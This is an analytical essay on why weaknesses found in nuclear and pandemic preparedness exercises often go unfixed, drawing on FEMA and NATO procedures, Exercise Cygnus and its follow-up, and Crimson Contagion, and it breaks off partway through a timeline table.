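# Why findings from nuclear and pandemic preparedness exercises go unimplemented

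## What has to happen after an exercise for a weakness to be fixed

In an emergency exercise, the people who would have to respond to a war, an epidemic or a chemical spill work through an invented one while observers note where the response breaks down. The organizers then write up the problems and recommend changes. Some of those changes happen, but often the same weakness turns up again in the next exercise or in a real emergency.

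Confusion over who is in charge is a well-documented example of a weakness that recurs. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a Florida review committee heard that the response had lacked a single person in charge. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, state officials recorded three separate sites for the incident command post within the first few hours. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission predicted that the command problems of September 11 would probably recur in any emergency of that size. It urged agencies nationwide to adopt the Incident Command System, a standard scheme for deciding who directs what at the scene. Hurricane Katrina struck the following year, and a White House review found that federal staff in the field often lacked even a basic understanding of that system. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) brings together these four reports. All four concern real disasters, but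 faults also recurred from year to year in CRESTED CAP, a series of Cold War exercises that practised reinforcing Europe with US aircraft.

### What each kind of exercise can reveal

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is the federal guide for US organizers. It covers seven types of exercise: four in which people talk (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and three in which they act in real time (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). FEMA describes what each type is for, and the limits of each follow from what that type leaves out.

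| Type | What participants do | What observers can learn | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans and roles | Whether people know the plan | Performance of any kind |
| Workshop | Draft a plan or agreement together | Where agencies disagree on paper | Whether the plan works |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Gaps in plans, unclear roles | Speed, stamina, equipment, stocks |
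| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in teams, and face the consequences | How leaders choose, and which choices matter most | Whatever the rules omit |
| Drill | Carry out one task for real | Whether a unit meets a set standard | Work with other units |
| Functional exercise | Make decisions and communicate in real time, as a headquarters staff | Whether the staff can manage under pressure | Whether people and supplies would arrive |
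| Full-scale exercise | Move people and equipment in real time, usually with several agencies | Whether the parts work together | Weeks of strain, or a disaster without warning |

The type of exercise matters to anyone who reads the report afterward. If a hospital manager at a tabletop exercise says she would draw extra ventilators from the regional store, nobody checks the store. If the report then records that supply arrangements worked, the only evidence is her statement. A functional exercise, which armed forces call a command-post exercise, tests more, because her request has to reach the right desk among a hundred others and somebody has to answer it. But no ventilators move. Only a full-scale exercise, or a drill at the store itself, can show whether the ventilators exist and work.

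Full-scale exercises also miss some problems. The incident managers whom Donahue and Tuohy consulted complained that organizers simplify procedures to save time and money, announce the date in advance and let the trouble build gradually, so nobody practices responding to an emergency that is huge from the start. People who are off shift that day miss the exercise, and different people take part in the next one.

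### What the report and the improvement plan contain

Under HSEEP, work on the after-action report begins before the exercise, when planners define good performance as a task, a size and a time limit. FEMA's sample target is to begin cleaning up hazardous releases at a given number of sites within a given time of the incident. Evaluators watch the exercise, compare what happened with the target, and look for the most basic cause of any gap. According to FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020), the 2020 revision includes root cause analysis and the rule that corrective actions be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound ("SMART").

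The finished report contains an overview of the exercise, an analysis of how each capability held up, and a list of corrective actions, specific changes meant to remove the weaknesses. Its findings can be strengths as well as weaknesses, and for each one FEMA wants a plain statement of the issue, a short analysis and the consequence. Senior leaders of the participating bodies confirm the evaluators' draft. This is practical because the same leaders will have to order the corrective actions, but it also gives them a chance to soften the criticism. At an after-action meeting, the participants then try to agree on the corrective actions and, for each one, a deadline and an owner, the person or body that must carry it out. The resulting list is the improvement plan.

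FEMA's example of a SMART corrective action could be completed without fixing the weakness it is meant to address. In the example, the organizations that respond to hazardous-material incidents in a fictional Central City are confused about their roles. The corrective action is a seminar to clarify those roles, with dates in September 2020 for finishing the planning and settling the guest list. There is no date for the seminar itself, no office within the city that has to hold it, and no later check on whether the responders are any less confused.

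FEMA's exercise manual has about 25 pages on designing an exercise and three on the improvement planning that follows. FEMA asks organizers to track corrective actions until they are done and to have a system for validating the completed ones. It leaves the process and timetable to each participating body, which answers to its own senior leaders.

FEMA released this edition on February 5, 2020, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020), and it still appears to be current. The accompanying forms are in use, and in a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA proposed to extend them and said that some of its grant programs require the information. It expects 253 state, local and tribal governments to submit 471 responses a year, taking 14,458 staff hours in total, or about 31 hours each. These responses include multi-year plans and requests for exercise support as well as after-action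 reports. The notice doesn't count how many weaknesses were fixed, which is outside its purpose. But a grant condition of this kind gets a document submitted without ensuring that the weaknesses are fixed.

### Lessons observed and lessons learned

Armed forces distinguish between lessons observed and lessons learned. A lesson observed, which British and NATO documents call a "lesson identified", is a weakness that someone has recorded but nobody has yet corrected. It becomes a lesson learned once someone has corrected it and there is evidence that people or systems now perform differently. Everyday usage blurs the two, so a report labelled "lessons learned" may contain only lessons observed.

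In the fourth edition of NATO's Lessons Learned Handbook (2022), the process begins when someone sees a result that differs from what they expected, for better or worse, and submits an observation. The observation counts as a "lesson identified" only after staff have analyzed it for a root cause, proposed a remedial action, and named a tasking authority, meaning a headquarters or other body with the power to order that action.

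The tasking authority then decides whether to approve the lesson. If it approves, its leaders must commit the resources at that point and appoint an "action body", which writes a plan with milestones and carries out the fix. If it declines, it "notes" the lesson, gives its reasons and archives the entry, which staff can then retrieve only with help from the managers of NATO's lessons database. Validation then checks that a completed fix has solved the original problem. The last step is to share the result.

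Validation is the weakest part of the scheme. NATO defines a lesson learned as an improved capability or performance "confirmed by validation when necessary", and the tasking authority that ordered the fix also decides how much to check it. It can ask an independent expert if time allows, and NATO considers an expert's opinion often sufficient. Two entries marked "lesson learned" can therefore rest on different evidence, one on a repeat exercise and the other on an expert's opinion. Some organizations also use "validation" for an earlier check on whether an observation should enter the process at all, so readers can't tell from the word alone which check was done.

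### Why responders think the same lessons recur

Donahue, a public-policy scholar who had worked as a firefighter and medic, and Tuohy, a homeland-security planner, wanted to know why so many lessons are observed but go no further. They interviewed experienced responders informally, read reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, and spent a full day with a group of senior incident managers, mostly of chief rank, from major US cities. (The article mentions eleven participants but names ten.) Members of the group had handled the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Katrina.

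Five subjects came up repeatedly in the reports and in the discussion: command, communications, planning, resource management and public relations. The managers blamed communications problems less on radios than on agencies that would not agree to a shared system or use it with discipline. They also described plans that agencies had weakened to avoid deciding who has authority, and a single piece of borrowed equipment that several agencies each counted in their own reserve.

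This evidence is only suggestive. The study involved no formal coding of the reports, covered only the lessons they highlighted, and excluded exercise reports, so its evidence on exercises is mainly the testimony of ten or eleven people. The categories are also a problem, because any large disaster strains command and communications, and the paper acknowledges that responders are most likely to notice trouble where most of the effort goes. Two reports can share the heading "communications" when one is about wrecked phone lines and the other about chiefs who would not talk to each other, so a recurring heading is weak evidence that a particular fault went unrepaired. The Incident Command System is a better case, because the 9/11 Commission had named the remedy before Katrina struck.

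The managers give several reasons why findings go unimplemented. Public attention fades within weeks, and by the time a report comes out, the money is gone and the leaders have moved on. Agencies fear blame, so they leave out of their reports the details anyone would need to act on them. Few agencies look for the causes of the problems they find. When an agency does adopt a new procedure, its staff seldom practice it enough, and under stress they go back to the old one. Money for corrective action and training is even scarcer than money for staff and equipment.

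Change can also come fast. Within eighteen months of the 1999 Columbine school shooting, police tactical teams across the United States rewrote their protocol for an active gunman. By contrast, the fire service took five years and many firefighters' deaths to adopt rapid intervention teams, which stand by to rescue trapped firefighters, although many in the service already knew the teams were necessary. The group attributed the speed of the Columbine change to frightened parents in every community, a local police department that admitted it had handled the shooting badly, and a police network that spread the new protocol to every department.

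Donahue and Tuohy conclude that the main problem is a lack of will and commitment, but a few paragraphs later they write that these problems recur because they are inherently hard, and that professionals would have adopted evident solutions long ago. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because deadlines and public scrutiny help where will is lacking but do little where nobody knows what would work. The explanation probably varies with the finding. The change in police tactics after Columbine required one profession to retrain, whereas a shared command structure requires dozens of agencies to give up some authority. Donahue and Tuohy think most big lessons are of this interagency kind, in which no single body can make the correction alone.

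### Five steps, and how each one fails

FEMA and NATO use different terms, but their procedures require much the same steps. Someone must write the finding so that others can act on it, assign it to an owner, pay for the fix, disclose the finding to the people who need it, and prove that the weakness is gone.

A badly written finding is usually one that nobody could disagree with. "Coordination should improve," for example, includes no cause and nothing to measure. No one can tell whether it has been addressed, so it can reappear in later reports in almost the same words.

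Even when a finding is clear, assignment can fail because each organization assumes that another is responsible for the fix. In the improvement plan, the owner column is then blank, or it lists a committee, or it lists an office with no authority over the others involved. Findings that involve several agencies are most at risk.

An unfunded fix looks like a delayed one because the deadline moves, or the owner does the cheap part, such as revising a plan or holding a seminar, and leaves the stockpile for later. NATO guards against this by requiring leaders to commit resources when they approve a lesson. FEMA's chapter on improvement planning has no equivalent rule.

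Disclosure has failed when people are surprised by a problem already on record, such as when a hospital in an emergency runs into a problem that a national report described years earlier. Causes include secrecy and inattention. NATO's list of common excuses includes the claim that an enemy could exploit the information and, from people who never look for lessons, the claim that others will flag any that matter.

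The hardest failure to see from outside is a fix that was never tested, because the paperwork looks complete. The owner of the corrective action has reported it finished, but nobody has run a later exercise or check that puts the capability under the same strain. An Oklahoma City chief told Donahue and Tuohy that after the 1995 bombing "we thought we were ready", but the same problems came back in the next major incident.

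The order of these steps can vary, since a retest may show that a finding needs rewriting. An open finding is not always a failure. A government may estimate the cost of the repair and decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, and NATO's "noted" lessons leave room for such decisions. It matters whether someone made that decision and recorded the reason, or the finding lapsed without one.

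Whether an exercise rehearsed the right emergency is a separate question from whether anyone acted on its findings. Showing that Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 influenza rehearsal, used the wrong virus, for example, would not show whether its findings were implemented. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study objected strongly that after 2001 federal mandates had them practicing for weapons of mass destruction when they expected more ordinary disasters. But the choice of scenario may matter less than it seems, because none of the recurring lessons in the study was specific to one kind of hazard.

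## Exercise Cygnus, 2016: what it found and what was done by 2020

The British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic, in October 2016, a little over three years before Covid-19 reached the country. The follow-up is unusually well documented because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel evidence, obtained the internal papers and questioned the ministers and officials responsible.

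### Week seven of an invented pandemic

The Department of Health commissioned the exercise from Public Health England, whose *Annex B* (2020) is the fullest account of it. The agency finished the report in July 2017, but the health secretary officially published it only in October 2020 (Hancock, 2020).

More than 950 people took part. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health services of England and Wales, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons, and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of public services that plan for emergencies in their area. Cygnus was a command-post exercise, and most people took part from their usual workplaces. The organizers built the three days around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Two of the meetings were for officials and two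 were for ministers.

The scenario began in the seventh week of a "swan flu" pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it, and hospitals expected to be full within days. The exercise therefore skipped the weeks in which a government detects a new disease and decides how hard to try to stop it. British plans divided pandemic response into five phases (detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery), and Cygnus concentrated on treatment and escalation.

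### What went wrong in the exercise

Public Health England judged that the country's command arrangements were a sound basis for a response, but that its plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It grouped 22 lessons under four themes. The government needed a single "concept of operations", a document explaining how all the parts of the response fit together. It should consider emergency legislation, and it needed to better understand how the public would react. In some areas it lacked surge capacity, the ability to move extra staff and other resources quickly to where demand was highest.

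On the first day, demand was far above what hospitals could meet, and participants considered population-based triage, a system for choosing which patients to treat when there are too few staff and beds for everyone. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had draft proposals for it. But nobody had settled what would trigger it, whether national or local leaders would decide to use it, or whether doctors would go along with it. There was also no plan for explaining it to the public.

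The health service also proposed to free beds by "reverse triage", moving patients out of hospital and into social care. Local responders doubted that the care system could look after them. The plan relied on spare capacity in social care, which nobody had an agreed way of measuring, and one of the 22 lessons was that the government should develop a method for assessing that capacity and how far it could expand.

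Planning for excess deaths was also poor. In one area, each council had its own plan but there was none for the area as a whole, and responders complained that they had no central advice on storing bodies. Some of the plans that people consulted mentioned organizations that no longer existed. Other organizations had no written plans and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that knowledge was being lost as people left. One participant pointed out that Public Health England's emergency managers could support every forum taking part in the exercise, but would have many more to cover in a real pandemic (there were 42 in all). In its press messages during the exercise, the agency told the fictional public that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu".

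Some of these weaknesses had appeared in earlier exercises, which *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry, lists. After a 2003 tabletop exercise on SARS, the organizers recommended a strategy for care homes. At Exercise Taliesin in Wales in 2009, the concerns were excess deaths, social care and schools. A Welsh run of Cygnus in 2014 raised doubts about whether private care homes had robust plans, and in April 2016 participants in Scotland's Exercise Silver Swan worried about mortuary space and extra staff. The care home findings are more specific than a shared heading such as "capacity", and they suggest that by 2016 British planners had known for 13 years that they lacked a good answer for care homes in an epidemic.

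### The board that was supposed to fix it

In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, chaired a meeting of the National Security Council subcommittee on civil emergencies. The meeting started a program of work on pandemic influenza, which she called the greatest risk the country faced. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting referred to the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. This may be partly because Public Health England did not finish its report until five months later, although the departments involved had taken part in the exercise only four months before the meeting.

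The work went to a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business, and the Department of Health. Its April 2017 plan covered hospital surge and triage, adult social care, excess deaths, staff absence in essential industries, draft legislation, public communications and work with the local forums. Everything was due by early 2018.

The plan left out three things the subcommittee had asked for. Ministers had wanted officials to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home to slow the virus, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. None of these was among the 22 lessons, so no later list of progress on Cygnus included them.

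The board fell behind early. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat (the Cabinet Office unit for emergencies), warned the national security adviser that the program lacked resources and that pressure on the Department of Health was the main risk to it. By April 2018 the original deadline had passed, and the two ministers responsible wrote to their colleagues that much had been achieved but there was "more to do". They promised an update in early 2019. The subcommittee that had ordered the work last met in February 2017. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. After the November 2019 meeting, it next met on January 23, 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading in China.

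Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018 and held the post throughout the year in which the board did not meet. He told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

### How much was finished when Covid-19 arrived

In the first months of the pandemic, officials reviewed the 22 lessons and recorded the progress on each. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published their record as *Lessons identified from Exercise Cygnus and progress made in implementing them*, and Hallett treats it as the position in June 2020. The officials considered eight lessons fully addressed and six partly addressed. Work on the other eight was "still ongoing".

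| Status | Officials' total | Lessons with this status, going by the individual entries | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 8 | Training standards; specialist advice for local responders; meetings of the four nations' health ministers; hospital triage; surge arrangements; staff absence; situation reports; military help; the voluntary sector | Guidance, briefing papers, reviews and new working groups |
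| Partly done | 6 | National planning to support local plans; effects of school closures; British nationals abroad; measuring social care capacity; expanding social care capacity | Some owners had finished and others had not; work on social care stopped partway |
| Not done | 8 | Strategy for antiviral drugs; delivery of antiviral drugs; three lessons on public communications; information for local decision-makers; excess deaths; contingency plans and guidance | Drafts, continuing reviews and paused programs |

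The third column has nine lessons in the first row and five in the second, each one off from the officials' total. The eight lessons in the last row match. The officials did not say which lessons made up each total, and a few entries cover two lessons. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they counted specialist advice for local responders, which appears to share its entry with the lesson on training, as only partly done.

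Other official counts differ more widely. In November 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) stated that the government had accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Hallett counts 14 of the 22 as incomplete, including those partly done. Both statements can be true, because a program that officials start and then pause has still been "taken forward". Hallett reports that eight of 22 recommendations were incomplete in Scotland, including the fit-testing of protective masks. No lesson in the UK document mentions fit-testing, so the Scottish government may have been working from a different list.

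Of the eight "completed" lessons, the two on hospitals are the most questionable. The lesson on triage was that "further work is required to inform consideration of the issues", and the one on surge was also that more work was needed. In response to both, NHS England and the health department wrote two briefing papers for the chief medical officer, one on hospital triage and one on social and community care, and published neither. The guidance that hospital staff would have used was still in preparation in November 2019, and NHS England meant to publish it only when a pandemic came. Hallett lists surge planning for health and social care among the work still incomplete in January 2020. She and the officials agree about what existed but disagree about whether two unpublished papers are enough to count the lesson as completed.

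Some other entries describe events during the Covid-19 response. Officials marked the lesson on ministers' meetings complete partly because the meetings were taking place at the time, and their evidence on situation reports included a daily data collection from care homes that was running for Covid-19. On staff absence, they had written a checklist for businesses but had not sent it out. The figure of eight is therefore probably too high as a count of what was ready in January 2020. The figure for unfinished work is also imperfect. It includes the lesson on antiviral drugs, although the government did hold a stockpile. Officials left that lesson open partly because they reviewed the stockpile plans continuously, so it might never have closed.

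For most of the lessons reported complete, the evidence is a document, a meeting or a new arrangement. No entry cites a rerun of the Cygnus scenario to test the changes.

### The effect of planning for a no-deal exit

Ministers and officials who gave evidence often blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without an agreement. The papers partly support them. At the board's meeting in November 2018, Hammond reported that no-deal planning had grown sharply over the previous few months. The chair replied that prioritising it should not mean other areas lost priority, which was hard to reconcile with a fixed number of staff. By January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had paused everything except its no-deal work and "a small number of essential activities".

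Several of the changes prompted by Cygnus were unfinished when the pause began. Officials had drafted a strategy for community care and sent it to the devolved governments and the medical royal colleges for comment in February 2019, but the staff then moved to work on the EU exit. Directors of adult social care had produced advice on pandemic planning in 2018, but the health department suspended the further planning that was to build on their recommendations. The concept of operations, which Public Health England had put at the top of its four themes, was to be the last part of the program, and work on it never properly began.

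The pause did more damage because officials planned to revise the government's main pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, only once every workstream was finished. New guidance for the public and businesses and an updated public communications strategy had to wait for that revision. According to Hallett, the equivalent board in Wales appears to have decided that nothing should happen until the UK board had updated the strategy. The delay in London therefore held up people elsewhere who had their own staff. Scotland's board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because of Yellowhammer. Northern Ireland had no functioning executive from 2017 to 2020, and its health department paused a review of surge guidance throughout 2019.

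But no-deal planning doesn't seem to explain the whole delay. Hammond warned about resources in August 2017, and by April 2018 the program was already about a year late. It was two years late by January 2020, so no-deal planning coincides with the second year of delay much better than with the first. Hallett concludes that the work would have overrun "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not".

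However, NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry public hearings* (2023), a briefing for hospital managers, reports that Bruce Mann and David Alexander, the inquiry's expert witnesses on emergency planning, said no-deal planning from 2016 onwards inevitably took time and energy away from civil emergencies. If they are right, the effect began before the formal pause. Hammond also described a run of other emergencies from 2016 that strained her fairly small team, and another official counted at least 32 events since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to rearrange its priorities. Another interruption was therefore predictable, but the board's timetable had little room for one.

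The pause was at least deliberate, and officials put it in writing and reported it to a minister. A government facing a possible no-deal Brexit within months could reasonably put that ahead of a pandemic that might not come for decades. The board's failure to meet for a year is harder to defend, since one short meeting would have shown which pieces were nearly finished. When it met in November 2019, it heard that the capacity to manage excess deaths in some areas was probably well below what the government's planning assumed.

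### What the exercise did produce

The most useful result of Cygnus was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill. Participants had listed the legal restrictions that would hinder a response, and officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department then worked with the devolved governments on the draft, which included the power to close schools. In 2020 it became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act, the emergency law under which much of the British response operated. This work may have survived when other improvements stalled because a draft bill is easy to keep and does not depend on how many nurses a country has.

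The lesson on school closures was also only half finished. The Department for Education was supposed to study how closures would affect society. Officials reported that the legal clause was complete and that the department had done some planning, but they named no study. When Covid-19 came, ministers had a prepared legal basis for closing schools but apparently no research on what closing them would do.

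Other products were smaller. The government set up a Moral and Ethical Advisory Group, whose principles on fair access to treatment guided decisions during Covid-19. NHS England published a new operating framework for pandemic influenza in December 2017. The local government ministry ran four workshops in early 2018 for more than 70 people from the local forums, and the forums received a written standard for pandemic planning. Public Health England updated its list of the social care addresses where it would deliver protective equipment in an influenza pandemic. Prison officials fully reviewed their preparedness, used the review to write staffing assumptions, and said that work helped them in 2020.

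### The officials' defense and the inquiry's judgment

NHS Providers reports that the health department asked the inquiry to judge its decisions in the context of the time, not through a "retro-scope". Officials had reason to concentrate on influenza. Hammond testified that the government's 2019 risk assessment rated an influenza pandemic higher for combined likelihood and impact than any other kind. The department has also emphasized that Cygnus was "not designed to consider other potential pandemics" or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

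It is fair to object that criticism of the scenario relies on hindsight. That objection is a much weaker defense of the unfinished work, because the government itself set the early 2018 deadline and the lessons came from the kind of pandemic it expected.

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister from 2018 to 2020, offered a different defense, telling the inquiry that no-deal planning had made the UK "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. Michael Gove, who took charge of the Cabinet Office's no-deal work in 2019, agreed. The inquiry also heard that the preparations had improved the government's knowledge of supply chains and increased its stocks of critical medicines. The progress document partly supports this. In it, officials credit no-deal planning with better data from local areas and a greater ability to move staff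 between departments. The ethics group also did its first work for Yellowhammer.

Hallett records these benefits, but says the system relied on stopping preparations for one emergency to concentrate on another. She writes of Cygnus that "lessons that could and should have been learned were not learned". She thinks governments had come to treat exercises and their reports as ends in themselves, and had created processes for solving problems instead of solving them. Dowden's argument also covers only part of the gap, because extra civil servants can answer phones, order supplies and process data, but they could not make up for having only a draft plan for community care.

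### Would finishing the work have changed 2020?

Hallett writes that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had properly implemented the lessons of past exercises. Her claim covers Cygnus and all the other past exercises, including Exercise Alice, a rehearsal of a coronavirus outbreak eight months before Cygnus. She also assumes that the government had already adopted the more open and regular exercises she recommends. Implementing only the 22 lessons of Cygnus would have improved preparedness less.

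Only two of the 22 lessons, both on antiviral drugs, are specific to influenza. Finishing those two would not have helped against a coronavirus, because the stockpiled drugs were not designed to work on one. The other 20 cover matters that arise in any large pandemic, such as staff absence, care homes, mortuaries and public messages. By the officials' count, 14 lessons were incomplete, including both antiviral ones, so the other 12 would have been relevant in 2020. The difference between influenza and Covid-19 does not explain why those 12 were unfinished.

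Even the general lessons, however, reflected assumptions from the scenario. Officials had concluded from Cygnus that food companies were well prepared for staff absence, but in 2020 the problems came from a rush of shoppers and the closure of restaurants and cafés. Participants had also assumed that British nationals abroad would come home only for medical care. "Repatriation" in the exercise meant returning bodies, and nobody considered how to bring back living people after airlines stopped flying. Completing every action on the Foreign Office's list would not have produced a plan for that.

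The benefit of finishing the rest of the board's program is clearest in social care. The program's second year was meant to settle how care providers would report their situation in a pandemic and to give them updated guidance. In 2020 the government had to build its daily reporting on care homes while people in them were falling ill, and having the system ready earlier would very likely have helped. A finished framework for excess deaths and an agreed communications strategy would also have saved officials time when they were busiest, as the draft bill did.

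It is more doubtful that carrying out the lessons would have improved hospital capacity. England's former chief medical officer, Sally Davies, told the inquiry that the health service had run at full capacity every winter for more than a decade, and other evidence described severe staff shortages and unfit buildings. Going by the wording of the lessons, full implementation would have produced detailed rules for triage and for moving staff, but no more beds or nurses. Supplying the missing capacity that Public Health England had identified would have required years of extra spending that no one had agreed to. Public Health England also recommended a protocol for discharging patients quickly to care homes and other settings, which might have done harm. Quick discharge frees beds but can carry infection to the people most at risk from it, and none of the 22 lessons was about testing patients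 before they left hospital.

None of the 22 lessons called for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing, quarantine or border controls, which were the largest gaps of early 2020. Hallett acknowledges that no exercise in any of the four nations had practiced mass testing or lockdown. The three requests from the February 2017 meeting that the board left out of its plan were more relevant, since staying at home and other ways of slowing transmission became central to the response three years later. Work on them might have given ministers an assessment of lockdown, including its harms, before they needed one. It might also have produced an unread paper or a conclusion that such measures were impractical.

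The number of deaths that completing the work would have prevented is unknown, and Hallett does not give an estimate. It would have depended on when ministers acted, how the public responded, and whether staff under pressure used the plans. Cygnus gave some reason to doubt that they would, since participants had relied on memory as much as on documents. It is also uncertain what the diverted staff would have finished in 2019 without a no-deal exit to plan for, given how slowly the board had moved in 2018.

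## Crimson Contagion, 2019: findings that came months before the pandemic

American officials had about five months between the end of Crimson Contagion, a national rehearsal of an influenza pandemic, and the first confirmed case of Covid-19 in the United States, whereas British officials had more than three years to act on Cygnus. Lack of time is a much more plausible excuse in the American case, though it explains inaction on some findings better than on others.

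### Four events and an invented virus

The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion as a series of events. On January 23 and 24, 2019, its staff worked through the department's influenza plans in a tabletop exercise. Officials from Chicago and Illinois did the same with city and state plans on April 10. At a seminar on May 14 and 15, federal agencies discussed how they would organize a national response. The series ended with a functional exercise from August 13 to 16. Twelve states took part, along with 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and more than 100 private organizations.

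HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) says the organizers wanted to practice responding to an emergency that FEMA does not lead. FEMA directs the federal response to hurricanes and floods, and other agencies are used to working with it. In a pandemic, federal plans put HHS in charge and FEMA in support. HHS said its experience with the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown the need for practice.

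In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza and carry it home, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The stockpiled vaccine doesn't match the strain but can serve as a first, "priming" dose. Forecasters in the scenario see a 90 percent chance of a pandemic of very high severity, with 110 million people ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead in the United States. These figures were projections for the whole pandemic, while the four days of play covered a much earlier point, when cases were still climbing.

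Crimson Contagion, like Cygnus, skipped the first weeks of its simulated outbreak. It began 47 days after the first American case, which in the Covid-19 pandemic would have been about March 8, 2020. Its findings are therefore of little use for explaining the slow start to testing that February.

### The seven groups of findings

HHS listed 33 key findings in seven groups. About nine of the findings were strengths. For example, 24 of the 29 agencies invited to a virtual National Security Council meeting on August 15 joined without serious technical trouble.

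The first group of findings is about legal authority. HHS was supposed to lead, but it could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for the work. FEMA can do both in a disaster, by issuing "mission assignments" and paying for them from its Disaster Relief Fund. Presidential directives added to the confusion. One from 2003 puts the secretary of homeland security in charge of federal operations, while one from 2016 lets another department lead in an unusual emergency but doesn't explain how. At the August 15 meeting, agencies still did not know whether their tasks would come from HHS or FEMA. HHS recommended that the government write into policy the department's power to lead, direct and fund the response to public health emergencies. It also recommended that the National Security Council consider a working group to clarify the 2016 directive.

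Participants estimated that manufacturing vaccine alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS had little emergency money, and a special request to Congress could take more than two months to produce funds. In the meantime, other countries would be buying the masks and drugs. The proposed correction was a $10 billion contingency fund, which Congress and the White House budget office "should consider creating". A smaller problem was that federal officials told states verbally that they could redirect existing preparedness grants for 30 days, but never gave the written approval states needed to spend the money. HHS recommended written guidance.

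During the exercise, it was again unclear who led the federal response. Neither of the two main federal plans, the Biological Incident Annex of 2017 and the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan of 2018, explained how the government should organize itself when HHS leads. Some officials thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led only the medical side and FEMA handled the wider consequences. When participants tried the second arrangement, state officials could not tell whom to report to. HHS recommended forming a joint task force with FEMA to revise both plans.

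Coordination suffered because states did not know where to send their questions. They sent some to the Food and Drug Administration that belonged with the Department of Agriculture. Several went unanswered even after the people running the exercise intervened. The recommended fix was a diagram showing where to send requests and a way for states to track them.

HHS and FEMA used separate information systems for situational assessment (keeping an accurate, shared picture of the emergency), and the two systems could not exchange data. A health liaison at FEMA's operations center who received a question in FEMA's system had to retype it into the HHS system, wait for the answer, and retype the answer in FEMA's system. HHS recommended looking for a way to automate the transfer and, until then, giving selected health staff accounts and training on FEMA's system.

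The largest physical shortfall is in the resources group of findings. The United States could not make enough vaccine, protective equipment, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and officials expected other countries to keep their own stocks. HHS recommended promoting the growth of domestic industry, without saying who should do it or by when. In the funding group, it advised itself only to "consider authorizing the development of a legislative proposal" on the subject. One state also asked for its full allocation of ventilators and priming doses, to have them in place before cases rose. HHS refused based on its own assessment, although the state had understood that the supplies were already allocated to it and that it would judge its own needs. The recommended correction was for HHS to consider publishing a strategy for deciding such requests.

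Public information problems were most acute over schools. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised states to delay opening schools for six weeks, but in many places the local district decides, so some schools closed and others stayed open. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and state officials pointed out that some children get their only hot meal at school. HHS recommended working with the states to explain the differences to the public, and having CDC write guidance that accounts for the economic and social costs.

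Some of the confusion came from the exercise itself. HHS noted that by day 47 of a real pandemic the agencies would probably have sorted out the conference call schedule that had confused the states, and that CDC had not used all of its usual information-sharing systems. A few of the findings may therefore overstate the problem.

### What changed between October and January

HHS's October 2019 draft, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, contains 33 findings, as does the final version, and nearly all of them are the same. For the final version, HHS dropped a finding about poor communication of measures to cope with scarce supplies and added a strength, that the exercise had given states a chance to test their plans. It also moved funding into its own group, which raised the number of groups from six to seven.

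The main difference is that the draft has no recommendations. It mentions some fixes that participants suggested, such as the accounts on FEMA's system, but only the final version lists corrections. An agency that wanted to start work in October would have known in some detail what was wrong, but would have had to decide for itself how to fix it.

Some findings became sharper between HHS's October draft and the final report. The draft said state and local officials were unclear about what information they had to report. The final version says federal agencies had not given them a standard template, which puts the responsibility on the people who could correct the problem. The draft also said "some states" were unsure how supplies from the national stockpile would reach them, while the final version says a majority were. Only three of the twelve states had raised this during the exercise,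 but nearly all confirmed it at the meeting afterward.

Others became vaguer. The draft includes $2 billion for producing more antiviral drugs and $1 billion for protective equipment, syringes and similar supplies. Together with the $6.2 billion for vaccine, these total $9.2 billion, which largely explains the request for a $10 billion fund. In the final version, HHS replaced the two smaller figures with "several billions". It also softened a statement that the 2003 and 2016 directives conflict, saying instead that they do not align.

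### From the exercise to the emergency

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 13–16, 2019 | Functional exercise |
| September 2019 | An executive order on influenza vaccines tells HHS to estimate the cost of expanding domestic production |
| October 2019 | Draft report, with findings but no lists of recommendations |
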